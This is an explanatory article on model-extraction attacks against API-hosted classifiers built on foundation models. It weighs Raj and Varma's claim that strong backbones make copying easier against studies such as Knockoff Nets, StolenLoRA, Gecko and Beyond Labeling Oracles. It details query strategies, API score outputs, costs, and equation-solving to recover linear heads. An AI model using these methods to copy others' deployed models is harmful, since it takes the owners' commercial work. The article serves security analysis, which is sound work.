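# Do Classifiers Built on Foundation Models Trade Secrecy for Accuracy When Sold Through an API?

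## How a classifier is built on a foundation model, sold through an API and copied

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a bird species or an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam". A company that has trained a good classifier often keeps it on a server and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive answers. The customer never receives the model itself, but after many queries has a large set of inputs labeled with the model's answers, which is enough to train a rival. Researchers call this extraction, or model stealing. The deployed classifier is the victim, and the model the attacker trains on its answers is the copy.

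In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied small models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a prediction service. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and matched the original on every input they tested. The originals were logistic regressions and decision trees that the researchers had trained in their own accounts, and they were much simpler than the networks that companies deploy now.

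Many classifier owners now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. This gives them accurate classifiers for little money. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) argue that starting from a foundation model also makes the classifiers easier to copy, so an owner has to choose between accuracy and "privacy".

In the literature on machine-learning security, "secrecy" can mean the secrecy of the training data, as when an outsider tries to work out whether a certain patient's scan was among the examples. It can also mean the secrecy of the model, including its weights, its design and the behaviour that customers pay for. Raj and Varma mean the secrecy of the model, and their claim should be judged only in that sense. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that many attacks on training data work better for someone who has the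 weights, so stealing a model can also help an attacker get at the data behind it.

### Backbone and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns an input x into a vector of features z, typically several hundred or a thousand numbers that summarise the input. The head, which is the last layer, computes a score for each class k, sₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is an offset. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). These probabilities are the confidence scores, and the class with the highest one is the model's label.

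Nearly all the work of building the classifier goes into pretraining its backbone. The largest backbone in Raj and Varma's experiments is ViT-L/16, a Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) with about 303 million parameters. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in 21,841 classes. Open-source libraries distribute the pretrained weights, so a business with a few thousand labelled photographs can build a classifier from them, and anyone who wants to copy that classifier can start from the same weights.

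Owners adapt a backbone in three main ways. In linear probing, the owner keeps the published backbone unchanged and trains only the head. ViT-L/16 produces 1,024 features, so a ten-class head has 10 × 1,025 = 10,250 trainable parameters, roughly one for every thirty thousand in the backbone. Training takes little compute, and the resulting classifier is often good enough.

Full fine-tuning trains every layer of the backbone together with the head. It takes more computation than linear probing but can make the classifier much more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Raj and Varma's ViT-B/16 (a smaller Vision Transformer) labelled 94.12% of the test images correctly with linear probing and 98.33% with full fine-tuning. For ResNet-18, an older and much smaller convolutional network, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80.74% to 96.54%.

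LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lies between these. The owner freezes each chosen weight matrix W of the backbone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B, A and the head. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds 1,048,576 numbers; with an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, B and A together hold 16,384, or 1.6% as many.

What an outsider can download differs accordingly, provided that the owner started from a published backbone:

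| Method | What the owner trains | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | The head | The whole backbone, exactly as the classifier uses it | The head |
| LoRA | Small added matrices and the head | The frozen backbone | The added matrices and the head |
| Full fine-tuning | Every layer | The backbone's starting weights | The final weights of the whole network |

The owner's training data stays secret under all three methods, and usually the name of the backbone does too. Hiding the name gives little protection, because a copier can try several popular backbones and keep whichever best fits the original classifier's answers.

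### What the API returns and what it costs

An API can return only the most likely class (the top-1 label), a few classes with their scores, or the full list of confidence scores. Researchers disagree about which of these is realistic. Raj and Varma give their attacker only top-1 labels because, they argue, many real APIs return nothing more, though Amazon's services do return more.

Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels lets a business train an image classifier on its own photographs. According to *Analyzing an image with a trained model*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, each answer lists labels with a confidence percentage, and the caller chooses how many to see. Setting the minimum confidence to 0 returns every label. If the caller sets no minimum, AWS's technical reference, *DetectCustomLabels*, says the classifier returns the labels that pass a threshold fixed during training. Another setting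 caps the number of labels returned.

The company's text service, Amazon Comprehend, returns fewer scores. A sample answer in AWS's *Outputs for real-time analysis* shows three classes with scores of about 0.396, 0.276 and 0.272, each given to sixteen or more decimal places. The scores add up to about 0.94, so the answer omits classes that share the remaining 6% or so. According to an answer in a user-forum thread, *Why do I only get 3 classes in the inference results*, custom classifiers return only the top three classes. A top-three limit hides nothing when a classifier has three or fewer classes. The service's prompt-safety classifier, for example, sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, and returns a score for both, according to AWS's *ClassifyDocument*.

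The owner of a Rekognition custom model decides whether a copier sees its full scores. Calling the model requires permission, and an owner who resells the classifier can put its own service in front of Amazon's and pass on only the label.

Providers charge for classifiers by the query or by the hour. Cloud providers typically charge by the query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists ready-made label detection at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month and $0.0008 for the next ones. Amazon also charges per image for custom moderation, in which a customer trains a small adapter on top of Amazon's own content filter with as few as 20 labelled images. For Custom Labels, the customer instead pays $1 for each hour of training and $4 for each hour the model runs, even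 when no images are coming in. In one pricing example, 440,000 images take about 44 hours to process, so running a busy model costs around 40 cents per thousand images.

The copier pays whatever the owner charges, which may be far more than the going rate for ordinary image recognition. At that rate, $0.001 per image, 5,000 queries cost $5 and 60,000 cost $60. Google's minimum price in 2016 was 50 cents per thousand queries, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so queries are still cheap ten years later.

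### Extraction, step by step

Most later work builds on the procedure in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018). The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture, its training data or even what its output classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues trained four victim models, all ResNet-34 networks: one for 256 kinds of everyday object, one for 200 bird species, one for 67 types of indoor scene and one for five grades of diabetic eye disease.

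The attacker first collects proxy data, meaning inputs that stand in for the victim's training data. Orekondy and colleagues used either the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge or 550,000 from OpenImages. These photographs often matched the victims' tasks poorly. Only 1% of the bird species had a counterpart among ImageNet's classes, and none of the eye-disease grades did. A better-placed attacker may have in-distribution data, which comes from the same kind of source as the victim's training data.

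The attacker then sends images to the API. In the simplest version, the attacker draws them at random until the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker is able or willing to send, runs out. In an adaptive version, the attacker uses the results so far to choose which categories of image to draw from. This version favours categories where the victim's top score is far above its second-highest, where the victim's answers are varied, and where the partly trained copy's answers still differ from the victim's.

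The attacker stores each image with the victim's answer. These pairs are useful even though many look like nonsense to a person, since a bird classifier has to label a photograph of a truck as some kind of bird. The scores for the truck depend on where it falls relative to the victim's class boundaries, so the attacker can trace those boundaries using the scores from many such images.

The attacker then trains the copy by ordinary supervised learning, using the victim model's outputs in place of human labels. Orekondy and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and minimised the cross-entropy −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, summed over the stored images, where pₖ is the victim's probability for class k and qₖ is the copy's. This loss is smallest when the copy's probabilities match the victim's. If the API returns only a top-1 label, the attacker sets pₖ to 1 for that class and to 0 for the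 rest.

The last step is to test the copy on images that were not used to train either model. In laboratory studies, these come from the victim's held-out test set, which a real attacker would not have. With 60,000 random ImageNet queries, the copy of the object classifier reached 75.4% accuracy, against the victim's 78.8%. The figures were 68.0% against 76.5% for birds, 66.5% against 74.9% for indoor scenes, and 47.7% against 58.1% for eye disease. The bird result is the most surprising because the copy was trained without images of most of the species it had to name.

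The adaptive version saved many queries only when the attacker's pool contained the victim's own training images. The copy of the bird classifier then needed 10,000 queries to match what random drawing achieved with 60,000. With unrelated pools the savings were mostly marginal, which may be why Raj and Varma used random drawing for most of their experiments.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial API for identifying facial characteristics, using $30 worth of queries, and reported that the copy performed 76% to 82% as well as the original. They had no access to the provider's test data, so they built their test sets from the API's own answers, screened by hand. The percentages therefore reflect how well the copy imitates the API more than how often it is right about faces.

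*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks. The other is a simpler attack that queries the victim on a fixed set of inputs and trains on the scores. The attacker's queries come from a 20% slice of the same dataset that supplies the victim's training examples. These in-distribution queries make the attacker's job easier than it was in Orekondy and colleagues' experiments.

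### Accuracy and agreement

The literature uses two measures of how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Agreement, which some papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the victim and the copy give the same label, right or wrong. A copy can score higher than another on one measure and lower on the other.

Suppose a victim tells sparrows (S) from finches (F), and someone tests it and its copy on ten photographs:

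| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | S | S | S | S | S | F | F | F | F | F |
| Victim | S | S | S | F | S | F | F | F | S | F |
| Copy | S | S | S | S | S | F | S | F | F | F |

The victim mislabels photographs 4 and 9, so its accuracy is 80%. The copy mislabels only photograph 7, so its accuracy is 90%. They disagree on those three photographs and give the same label on the other seven, so agreement is only 70% even though the copy is the better bird classifier.

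Real copies behave like this too. Raj and Varma's victim, a linear-probed ResNet-18, was 80.74% accurate on CIFAR-10. Its copy was 82.97% accurate, and the two agreed on only 73.20% of the images. The copy had a stronger backbone, a ViT-L/16, and apparently avoided repeating some of the errors in its training labels.

The accuracies of two models set a minimum for how often they agree, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. That minimum is the sum of their accuracies minus 100%. In the bird example it is 80 + 90 − 100 = 70%, which is exactly how often the pair agrees. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they were built independently. High agreement between two very accurate models is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that one has captured anything specific to the other.

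### What a copier may want

Which measure matters depends on the attacker. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish between theft, where the attacker wants the model's commercial value without paying to develop it, and reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a substitute model to prepare a further attack. They then rank attackers' possible goals by difficulty.

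The easiest goal for a thief is a copy that does the task well. A thief who plans to sell a cheaper bird classifier needs it to be accurate but doesn't need it to repeat the victim's errors. Jagielski and colleagues classify Knockoff Nets as an attack of this kind.

Matching the victim's answers is harder than matching its accuracy, because the copy has to make the same mistakes. A fraudster who rehearses against a copy of a bank's fraud detector needs this kind of match, since an input that slips past the copy is useful only if it also slips past the original. Even agreement on ordinary test data can mislead such an attacker, because the inputs that matter are the doctored ones. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define fidelity relative to whatever distribution of inputs the attacker cares about. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible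 input. They prove that this is infeasible for some networks. A two-layer network of width 3k can output zero everywhere except in a region so small that finding it takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. Nobody would deploy this worst-case network, but it rules out an efficient method that works on every network.

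Recovering the victim's weights is the most ambitious goal, but an attacker cannot determine the exact weights from answers alone, because many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero), one can double everything that enters a unit and halve everything that leaves it, or reorder the units within a layer, without changing any output. An attacker can at best find one of these equivalent sets. Jagielski and colleagues did so for two-layer networks, given outputs in double precision. Their method is far from able to handle a fully fine-tuned Vision Transformer.

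A linear-probed classifier can be copied by solving equations, because its only secret weights are in the head. A copier who knows which public backbone the victim uses, and can prepare images in the same way, can compute the features z of any image without the API. From the softmax formula, the scores for classes 1 and 2 satisfy log(p₁/p₂) = (w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂), which is a linear equation in the unknown differences between the two classes' weights and biases. The probabilities depend only on these differences. With 1,024 features there are 1,025 unknowns for each pair of classes, so 1,025 sufficiently varied images determine them, and the same images serve for every pair. Tramèr and colleagues solved equations of this form to extract logistic regressions in 2016, and a linear-probed head is a logistic regression on public features. The method needs precise scores for all the classes.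 A top-1 label gives only the inequality that one class's score exceeds the others, and a copier who gets nothing else has to train on examples instead.

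## The case that foundation models make classifiers easier to copy

Raj and Varma base their case on the fact that the number of examples a copier needs to learn a victim's head from top-1 labels depends on the features the copier starts with. An owner who downloads a strong backbone has to train only a small part of the classifier to get good results, and a copier who downloads the same backbone, or a similar one, also has only a small part left to learn. If this is right, the features that make the classifier accurate also make it easy to copy. Raj and Varma presented the argument with Chetan Arora of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2024.

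The argument holds only if the copier can get a backbone at least as strong as the owner's, so it would not apply to an owner who had privately pretrained a better one.

### Seven victims and one copier

Raj and Varma built classifiers on seven public backbones. Four were ResNets with 11 million to 43 million parameters, pretrained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet-1K. Three were Vision Transformers pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K: ViT-S/16 with 22 million parameters, ViT-B/16 with 86 million and ViT-L/16 with 303 million. Raj and Varma count only the transformers as foundation models, but the ResNets were pretrained too, so the experiment compares weaker pretraining with stronger pretraining and includes no victim trained from scratch.

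The researchers adapted these backbones to three tasks: CIFAR-10, Indoor-67 (67 types of indoor scene) and Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object). The attacker sent each victim 5,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet and received only the top-1 label for each. The attacker used 4,500 of these labeled photographs to train the head of a ViT-L/16 and the other 500 to tune the training. The 4,500 training examples averaged 450 per class for CIFAR-10 but fewer than 18 per class for Caltech-256.

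### When the owner trains only the head

The first set of victims used linear probing. The table gives each victim's accuracy and its agreement with the ViT-L/16 copy, in percent.

| Victim's backbone | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 agreement | Indoor-67 accuracy | Indoor-67 agreement | Caltech-256 accuracy | Caltech-256 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74 | 73.20 | 54.70 | 40.22 | 67.75 | 46.23 |
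| ResNet-34 | 81.96 | 77.85 | 58.06 | 39.63 | 74.36 | 52.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24 | 71.56 | 45.97 | 44.70 | 58.47 | 44.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64 | 75.39 | 51.49 | 36.72 | 74.78 | 56.75 |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38 | 82.31 | 78.51 | 49.70 | 84.78 | 54.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12 | 91.10 | 82.76 | 46.79 | 87.67 | 54.72 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61 | 94.28 | 87.39 | 60.52 | 94.13 | 62.94 |

Moving from the smallest ResNet to the largest transformer raises agreement by 21 points on CIFAR-10, 20 on Indoor-67 and 17 on Caltech-256. The copy's accuracy also rises, from 82.97% to 94.53% on CIFAR-10, from 36.87% to 59.03% on Indoor-67 and from 47.42% to 62.83% on Caltech-256.

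Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. ResNet-34 and the transformer ViT-S/16 have almost the same number of parameters, yet the copy agreed more often with ViT-S/16 than with ResNet-34 on all three tasks, by ten points on Indoor-67 and by two on Caltech-256.

The results are less consistent among the middle-sized victims. On Caltech-256, the copy agreed with ResNet-101 more often than with either of the two smaller transformers. On Indoor-67, agreement for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differed by only two points, and with 1,340 test images, chance alone can move a figure near 50% by two or three points. Agreement on every task was highest for ViT-L/16, the only victim with the same backbone as the copier. Its high agreement could come from having the strongest features or from sharing those features with its copy.

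A classifier can also be easier to copy and still yield a copy much less accurate than the original. The copy of the ViT-L/16 scene classifier was right 59% of the time, against the victim's 87%. A customer who needed reliable labels for indoor scenes would be unlikely to accept it as a replacement. On CIFAR-10, the copy came within about three points of the victim, so the owner of that classifier has more reason to worry.

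### When the owner trains every layer

Raj and Varma repeated the attack on fully fine-tuned victims, again with a linear-probed ViT-L/16 as the copy. They tested six backbones as victims, excluding ViT-L/16.

| Victim's backbone | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 agreement | Indoor-67 accuracy | Indoor-67 agreement | Caltech-256 accuracy | Caltech-256 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.54 | 90.89 | 75.60 | 41.27 | 76.78 | 44.58 |
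| ResNet-34 | 97.41 | 93.96 | 78.73 | 41.42 | 81.39 | 52.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.62 | 93.80 | 81.64 | 48.28 | 86.00 | 60.23 |
| ResNet-101 | 98.42 | 93.10 | 82.61 | 49.48 | 88.70 | 61.67 |
| ViT-S/16 | 98.33 | 94.01 | 87.01 | 55.97 | 93.44 | 62.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.33 | 91.06 | 86.19 | 53.96 | 95.14 | 56.98 |

On CIFAR-10 the gap between the two families disappears. ResNet-34 and ViT-S/16 are both at about 94%, and ViT-B/16 is lower than three of the four ResNets. On Indoor-67 the transformers are still easier to copy, by at least four points. The result is mixed on Caltech-256, where ViT-B/16 is the most accurate victim, but its copy agreed with it less often than the copies of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 agreed with theirs. Raj and Varma again report higher agreement for the transformers, but this is clearly true only of Indoor-67.

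An owner choosing between these victims would face a different decision on each task. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 are within a tenth of a point of each other, and the ResNet is slightly easier to copy. On Caltech-256, ViT-B/16 is over six points more accurate than ResNet-101, and its agreement is almost five points lower. Indoor-67 is the only task where the more accurate family is consistently easier to copy.

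Across the two tables, agreement was higher after full fine-tuning than after linear probing in 16 of the 18 comparable pairs, even though full fine-tuning keeps more of the victim secret. Agreement rose from 73.20% with linear probing to 90.89% with full fine-tuning for the ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, and from 44.80% to 60.23% for ResNet-50 on Caltech-256. The amount of the victim that is public therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the victims' greater accuracy is an obvious alternative.

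### Why a strong backbone might help the copier

To look for a mechanism, Raj and Varma plotted the features that five of the backbones produce for CIFAR-10 test images. They used t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map and is designed to keep similar items close together. For ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, the images formed a well-separated cluster for each class, although neither backbone had been trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNet clusters were much less distinct. The transformers also produced well-separated clusters on the other two tasks.

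They hypothesize that a strong backbone does most of the classifying by sorting inputs into separate clusters. The head then only has to draw boundaries through the empty space between them, and a copier with similarly good features can do the same.

A toy example with a single feature shows why this would raise agreement. Suppose a backbone gives every sparrow a value between 0 and 3 and every finch a value between 7 and 10. The victim's head labels anything below 5 a sparrow. A copier who has seen few examples might put the cutoff at 4, but the two models still give every bird the same label, since no bird has a value between 4 and 5. If a weaker backbone instead spreads sparrows evenly from 0 to 6 and finches evenly from 4 to 10, the same error makes the models disagree about every bird between 4 and 5, which is one bird in six.

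t-SNE maps are only suggestive, because the method can exaggerate or hide gaps between clusters. A better test of the hypothesis comes from a further experiment in which Raj and Varma gave the copier the same backbone as the victim. Both sides used linear probing. If sharing a backbone were enough, the ResNet victims should have become easy to copy, but they didn't. A ResNet-18 copy agreed with a ResNet-18 victim on 69.42% of CIFAR-10 images and 25.27% of Caltech-256 images. The ViT-L/16 copy, whose backbone was different, had managed 73.20% and 46.23% against the same victims. The quality of the copier's features mattered more here than their being the same as the victim's.

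This experiment also included two more foundation models with the ViT-B/16 design, DINO and CLIP. DINO learns from images without labels, and this version was trained on ImageNet-1K, as the ResNets were. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and this version was trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images. These two and the original ViT-B/16 are the same size but differ in pretraining method and data.

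| ViT-B/16 pretraining, shared by victim and copy | Indoor-67 accuracy | Indoor-67 agreement | Caltech-256 accuracy | Caltech-256 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 82.76 | 51.49 | 87.67 | 61.14 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1K | 80.22 | 57.91 | 87.66 | 62.19 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 83.58 | 69.70 | 91.98 | 71.39 |

The Indoor-67 results are the best evidence in the study that pretraining affects copying apart from its effect on the victim's accuracy. The CLIP victim was less than one point more accurate than the victim pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but agreement was 18 points higher. The DINO victim was the least accurate of the three and still easier to copy than the ImageNet-21K one. DINO had learned from the same photographs as the ResNets, yet its agreement on Indoor-67 was at least 12 points higher than that of any ResNet copied with its own backbone, so a classifier can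 be easier to copy without a huge pretraining set.

Small differences in these results are unreliable. ViT-L/16 paired with itself appears both here and in the main linear-probing results, and its agreement differs between the two by about two points on Indoor-67 and on Caltech-256. The two sets of results also give different accuracies for the ViT-B/16 victim on CIFAR-10 (94.12% and 86.93%), so the table above omits CIFAR-10. Noise of this size is far too small to explain an 18-point gap.

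An experiment on a different problem later supported the idea that a simple head is easy to copy. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system in which the customer's computer runs a public encoder and the owner's server applies a secret predictor to the encrypted result. The paper compares two encoders based on the same ResNet50v2 backbone. One outputs only the backbone's final features, and the other combines features from many layers. Both produce about 100,000 numbers per image. With 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of the classifier that used only final features were 19 to 27 points more accurate than copies of the classifier that used features from many layers.

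This fits Raj and Varma's account well. By its last layer, a backbone has discarded most details that don't help to tell classes apart, so the secret predictor has little work left in separating them. When the encoder outputs more detail, the predictor has to do more to separate the classes, and the copier has more to learn.

But the same work suggests that accuracy and secrecy can improve together. An ordinary classifier built on ResNet50v2 was 94.54% accurate, and its copy reached 93.11% after 6,400 queries. The classifier built with *Gecko* was slightly more accurate, at 95.48%, yet its copy reached only 85.71%. Both classifiers had the same backbone, so the ordinary one was apparently easy to copy because of how it used that backbone.

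### What the copier gains from a better backbone

A foundation model can help the copier even when the victim isn't built on one. Raj and Varma used several models to copy a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-34 copy agreed with the victim on 64.53% of images, and a copy built on CLIP agreed on 77.12%.

The advantage was greater against a stronger victim. Against a linear-probed ViT-B/16 trained on Indoor-67, the ResNet-34 copy reached 25.44% agreement and the ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.79%. Against the smaller victims, especially on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet copy matched or beat the transformer copies. The attacker trained every layer of the ResNet copy but only the heads of the transformer copies, so the copies differed in training method as well as backbone.

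Whether a foundation model makes a victim easier to copy therefore depends on which model the attacker uses. In the experiment where both sides shared a backbone, a ResNet-34 copy agreed with a ResNet-34 victim on 45.22% of indoor scenes, compared with 25.44% for a ResNet-34 copy of a ViT-B/16 victim. Against an attacker limited to a ResNet, the foundation model would have been the safer choice. But owners can't assume attackers will be so limited, because the transformer's weights are just as easy to download.

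Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, measured how much it helps an attacker to have the same backbone as the victim. The victims were classifiers adapted with LoRA from a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The attacker started either from that same backbone or from a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet-1K by a different method, learning to fill in hidden patches of an image. In both settings, the attacker trained a LoRA copy with 10,000 queries and access to the victim's confidence scores.

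They tried several attacks. The Knockoff Nets attack drew its queries from three million web images. Their own attack needs only the names of the victim's classes. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. The attacker first trains a rough copy on pictures labelled with the class they are supposed to show, which uses no queries. The attacker then generates more pictures and sends the victim only those for which the rough copy has low confidence or predicts a class other than the intended one. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, in percent.

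| Task | Victim | Knockoff Nets, same backbone | Knockoff Nets, different backbone | StolenLoRA, same backbone | StolenLoRA, different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 88.09 | 70.95 | 6.77 | 73.23 | 50.14 |
| Caltech-256 | 94.47 | 85.69 | 41.34 | 89.30 | 65.01 |
| Indoor-67 | 85.52 | 79.18 | 41.79 | 82.61 | 65.07 |
| 101 foods | 91.07 | 82.53 | 14.47 | 80.57 | 44.53 |
| 102 flowers | 98.66 | 76.24 | 14.16 | 87.46 | 61.16 |

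With the victim's backbone, even the older attack produced a scene classifier within about six points of the original. With the other backbone, it lost 37 points on scenes and 64 on birds, and better queries recovered only part of the loss. So for a LoRA victim, having the public backbone can help a copier more than a better attack does.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The replacement backbone differed from the victim's and had also learned from about a twelfth as many images, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of sharing the victim's backbone from the benefit of having a better one. Wang and colleagues also tested no victims built on weaker backbones, so they measured only how much a suitable backbone helps the copier, which is half of Raj and Varma's claim.

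However, a test in *Gecko* suggests that matching the victim's encoder exactly doesn't always help. The attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using queries from STL-10, a collection of photographs with mostly the same classes. The attacker first used a similar encoder with a different backbone, then the victim's own backbone, and finally the victim's complete public encoder. Accuracy didn't consistently rise as the match got closer. A plausible reason is that CIFAR-10 is an easy task and the queries suited it well, so the attacker needed the victim's exact features less than for a task like telling 200 bird species apart. Together with the failure of ResNet copies against ResNet victims, this result suggests that the attacker needs good features for the task, and that the victim's own backbone is a reliable source of them.

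### More queries and other kinds of model

Raj and Varma checked whether their result depended on the budget of 5,000 queries. They copied linear-probed Indoor-67 victims with 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, using a ViT-B/16 copy because it trains faster. The transformer victims were easier to copy than the ResNet victims at every budget. The gap grew with the number of queries, so a copier who sends more queries gains more from attacking a foundation-model victim. At Amazon's rate for ordinary image labelling, 20,000 queries would cost $20.

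They also replaced random queries with images on which the partly trained copy was least certain and, separately, with images spread widely across the pool. The pattern stayed much the same. But all these checks used one task and linear-probed victims, so they don't cover fully fine-tuned victims, where the main result was weakest.

Vision Transformers date from 2020, and the backbones an owner would choose today are stronger. If the hypothesis is right, classifiers built on these newer backbones should be even easier to copy, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison with backbones released in 2025 or 2026.

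Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, copied GraphCLIP, a 128-million-parameter foundation model for graphs rather than images. These graphs are networks of linked items with text attached, such as research papers connected by citations. GraphCLIP turns an item and its neighbourhood into an embedding, a list of numbers much like the features of an image backbone. A separate text model turns a description of each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", into another embedding. GraphCLIP then assigns the item to the class whose embedding is most similar to the item's.

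The text model is public, so the attacker only needs to copy the graph part. Xu and colleagues sent graphs to GraphCLIP, collected the embeddings it returned and trained much smaller networks to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference. They then paired each copy with the public text model and tested it on seven datasets that GraphCLIP had not seen in pretraining.

One copy had a different architecture and 2.9 million parameters, about 2% as many as GraphCLIP. Its average accuracy was 62.0%, against 62.4% for GraphCLIP. (The gap is given as 0.15 points in the paper's abstract, but the paper's figures for the seven datasets give 0.44.) The two models agreed on 83% of items on average, while their accuracies alone would guarantee agreement on only about 24%. Since each model was right on only about 62% of items, the copy had clearly learned many of GraphCLIP's mistakes along with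 its correct answers. Training the copy took a little over two minutes on one graphics card, or 0.07% of the 56 hours GraphCLIP had taken.

Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect high agreement. Suppose the copy's embedding lies within a distance ε of the victim's on every item the attacker queried, and every new item lies within ε of some queried item in both models' embeddings. Then the two models' embeddings of a new item can differ by at most 3ε: one ε from the new item to the queried one in the victim's embeddings, one from the victim's embedding of the queried item to the copy's, and one back to the new item in the copy's embeddings. If all class embeddings have length 1, the two models can disagree only on close calls, where the copy scores its chosen class less than 6ε above the victim's. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's queries cover the kinds of item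 the copy will later classify.

The experiments with small budgets support this. On three academic and encyclopedia datasets, where GraphCLIP was 68.0% accurate on average, the same small copy reached 67.3% after 1,000 queries from a large collection of research papers. After 100 queries, it reached 62.8% and agreed with GraphCLIP on 73% of items. When the 1,000 queries came from PubMed, a set of medical papers that GraphCLIP had trained on, the copy's accuracy fell to 53.3%. Queries that resembled the test items improved the copy more than queries from GraphCLIP's own training data.

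The attacker did not need to see complete graphs either. In one experiment, the attacker knew the text attached to only 10% of the items in four of the pretraining graphs and 1% in the largest, and filled in the rest by averaging over neighbouring items. The best copy made from these graphs still agreed with GraphCLIP on between 86% and 95% of items, depending on the dataset.

These results show how cheaply someone can copy an expensive pretrained model, but they support Raj and Varma only indirectly. Xu and colleagues attacked an API that returns a whole embedding for each query, which gives the copier far more information than a top-1 label does. They also didn't run the same attack on a smaller, conventional graph model, so their figures can't show whether the foundation model was easier to copy.

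## The case that the API gives a copier little more than labels

Raj and Varma measured how closely a copy matches its victim, but not whether the copier could have built an equally good classifier by paying someone else to label the same photographs. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* and concluded that copying often saves the attacker very little.

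Shafran and colleagues' argument depends on what the attacker already has. Someone with suitable images and their labels can train a classifier without the victim model. Someone with suitable images but no labels can get labels from the API, but could also buy them elsewhere. Someone with no suitable images has to send unrelated ones, without knowing which answers are relevant to the task. An attacker therefore tends to face about the same costs as the owner did, and Shafran and colleagues think the literature often exaggerates the practical threat.

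Jagielski and colleagues had already called the victim a "labeling oracle" in 2019, when they described an attack on a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Shafran and colleagues added the claim that, for an attacker with good data, the victim is only a labeling oracle.

### How far the attacker's own images go

Attacks in the literature differ in the data the attacker holds, the rule for choosing among them and the number of queries, so it is hard to tell which one made an attack succeed. To isolate the effect of the data, Shafran and colleagues defined a baseline attacker who queries the victim only with a random share of the victim's own training data. The victim returns full confidence scores, which favors the attacker. They ran this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a text classifier for MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives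 accuracy in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, 10% of the training data | 79.21 | 77.85 |
| Copy, 50% of the training data | 92.09 | 81.94 |
| Victim | 95.54 | 83.64 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first copy took 5,000 queries and the second 25,000. Even with half the victim's training images, the attacker fell more than three points short.

The experiment behind the labelling argument compared copies trained on the same images with three sets of labels: the victim's confidence scores, its top-1 labels, and the dataset's true labels. The three copies performed nearly alike whatever share of the data the attacker held, so an attacker who could get the true labels gained almost nothing from the victim. When the attacker held 30% of the data, the copies also learned at about the same speed, so the victim's answers didn't save training time. Scores did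 help attackers who held few suitable images.

Shafran and colleagues also attacked a smaller and a larger CIFAR-10 victim model and found that size made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict Raj and Varma, because the three victim models were within two points of each other in accuracy and none used a foundation model.

The absence of foundation models matters more for the 79.21% figure. Raj and Varma's ViT-L/16 copy reached up to 94.53% using top-1 labels for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These photographs were not the victim's training data, but they were related to the task, since many ImageNet photographs show the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. A strong backbone can apparently replace much of the in-distribution data that Shafran and colleagues found so important.

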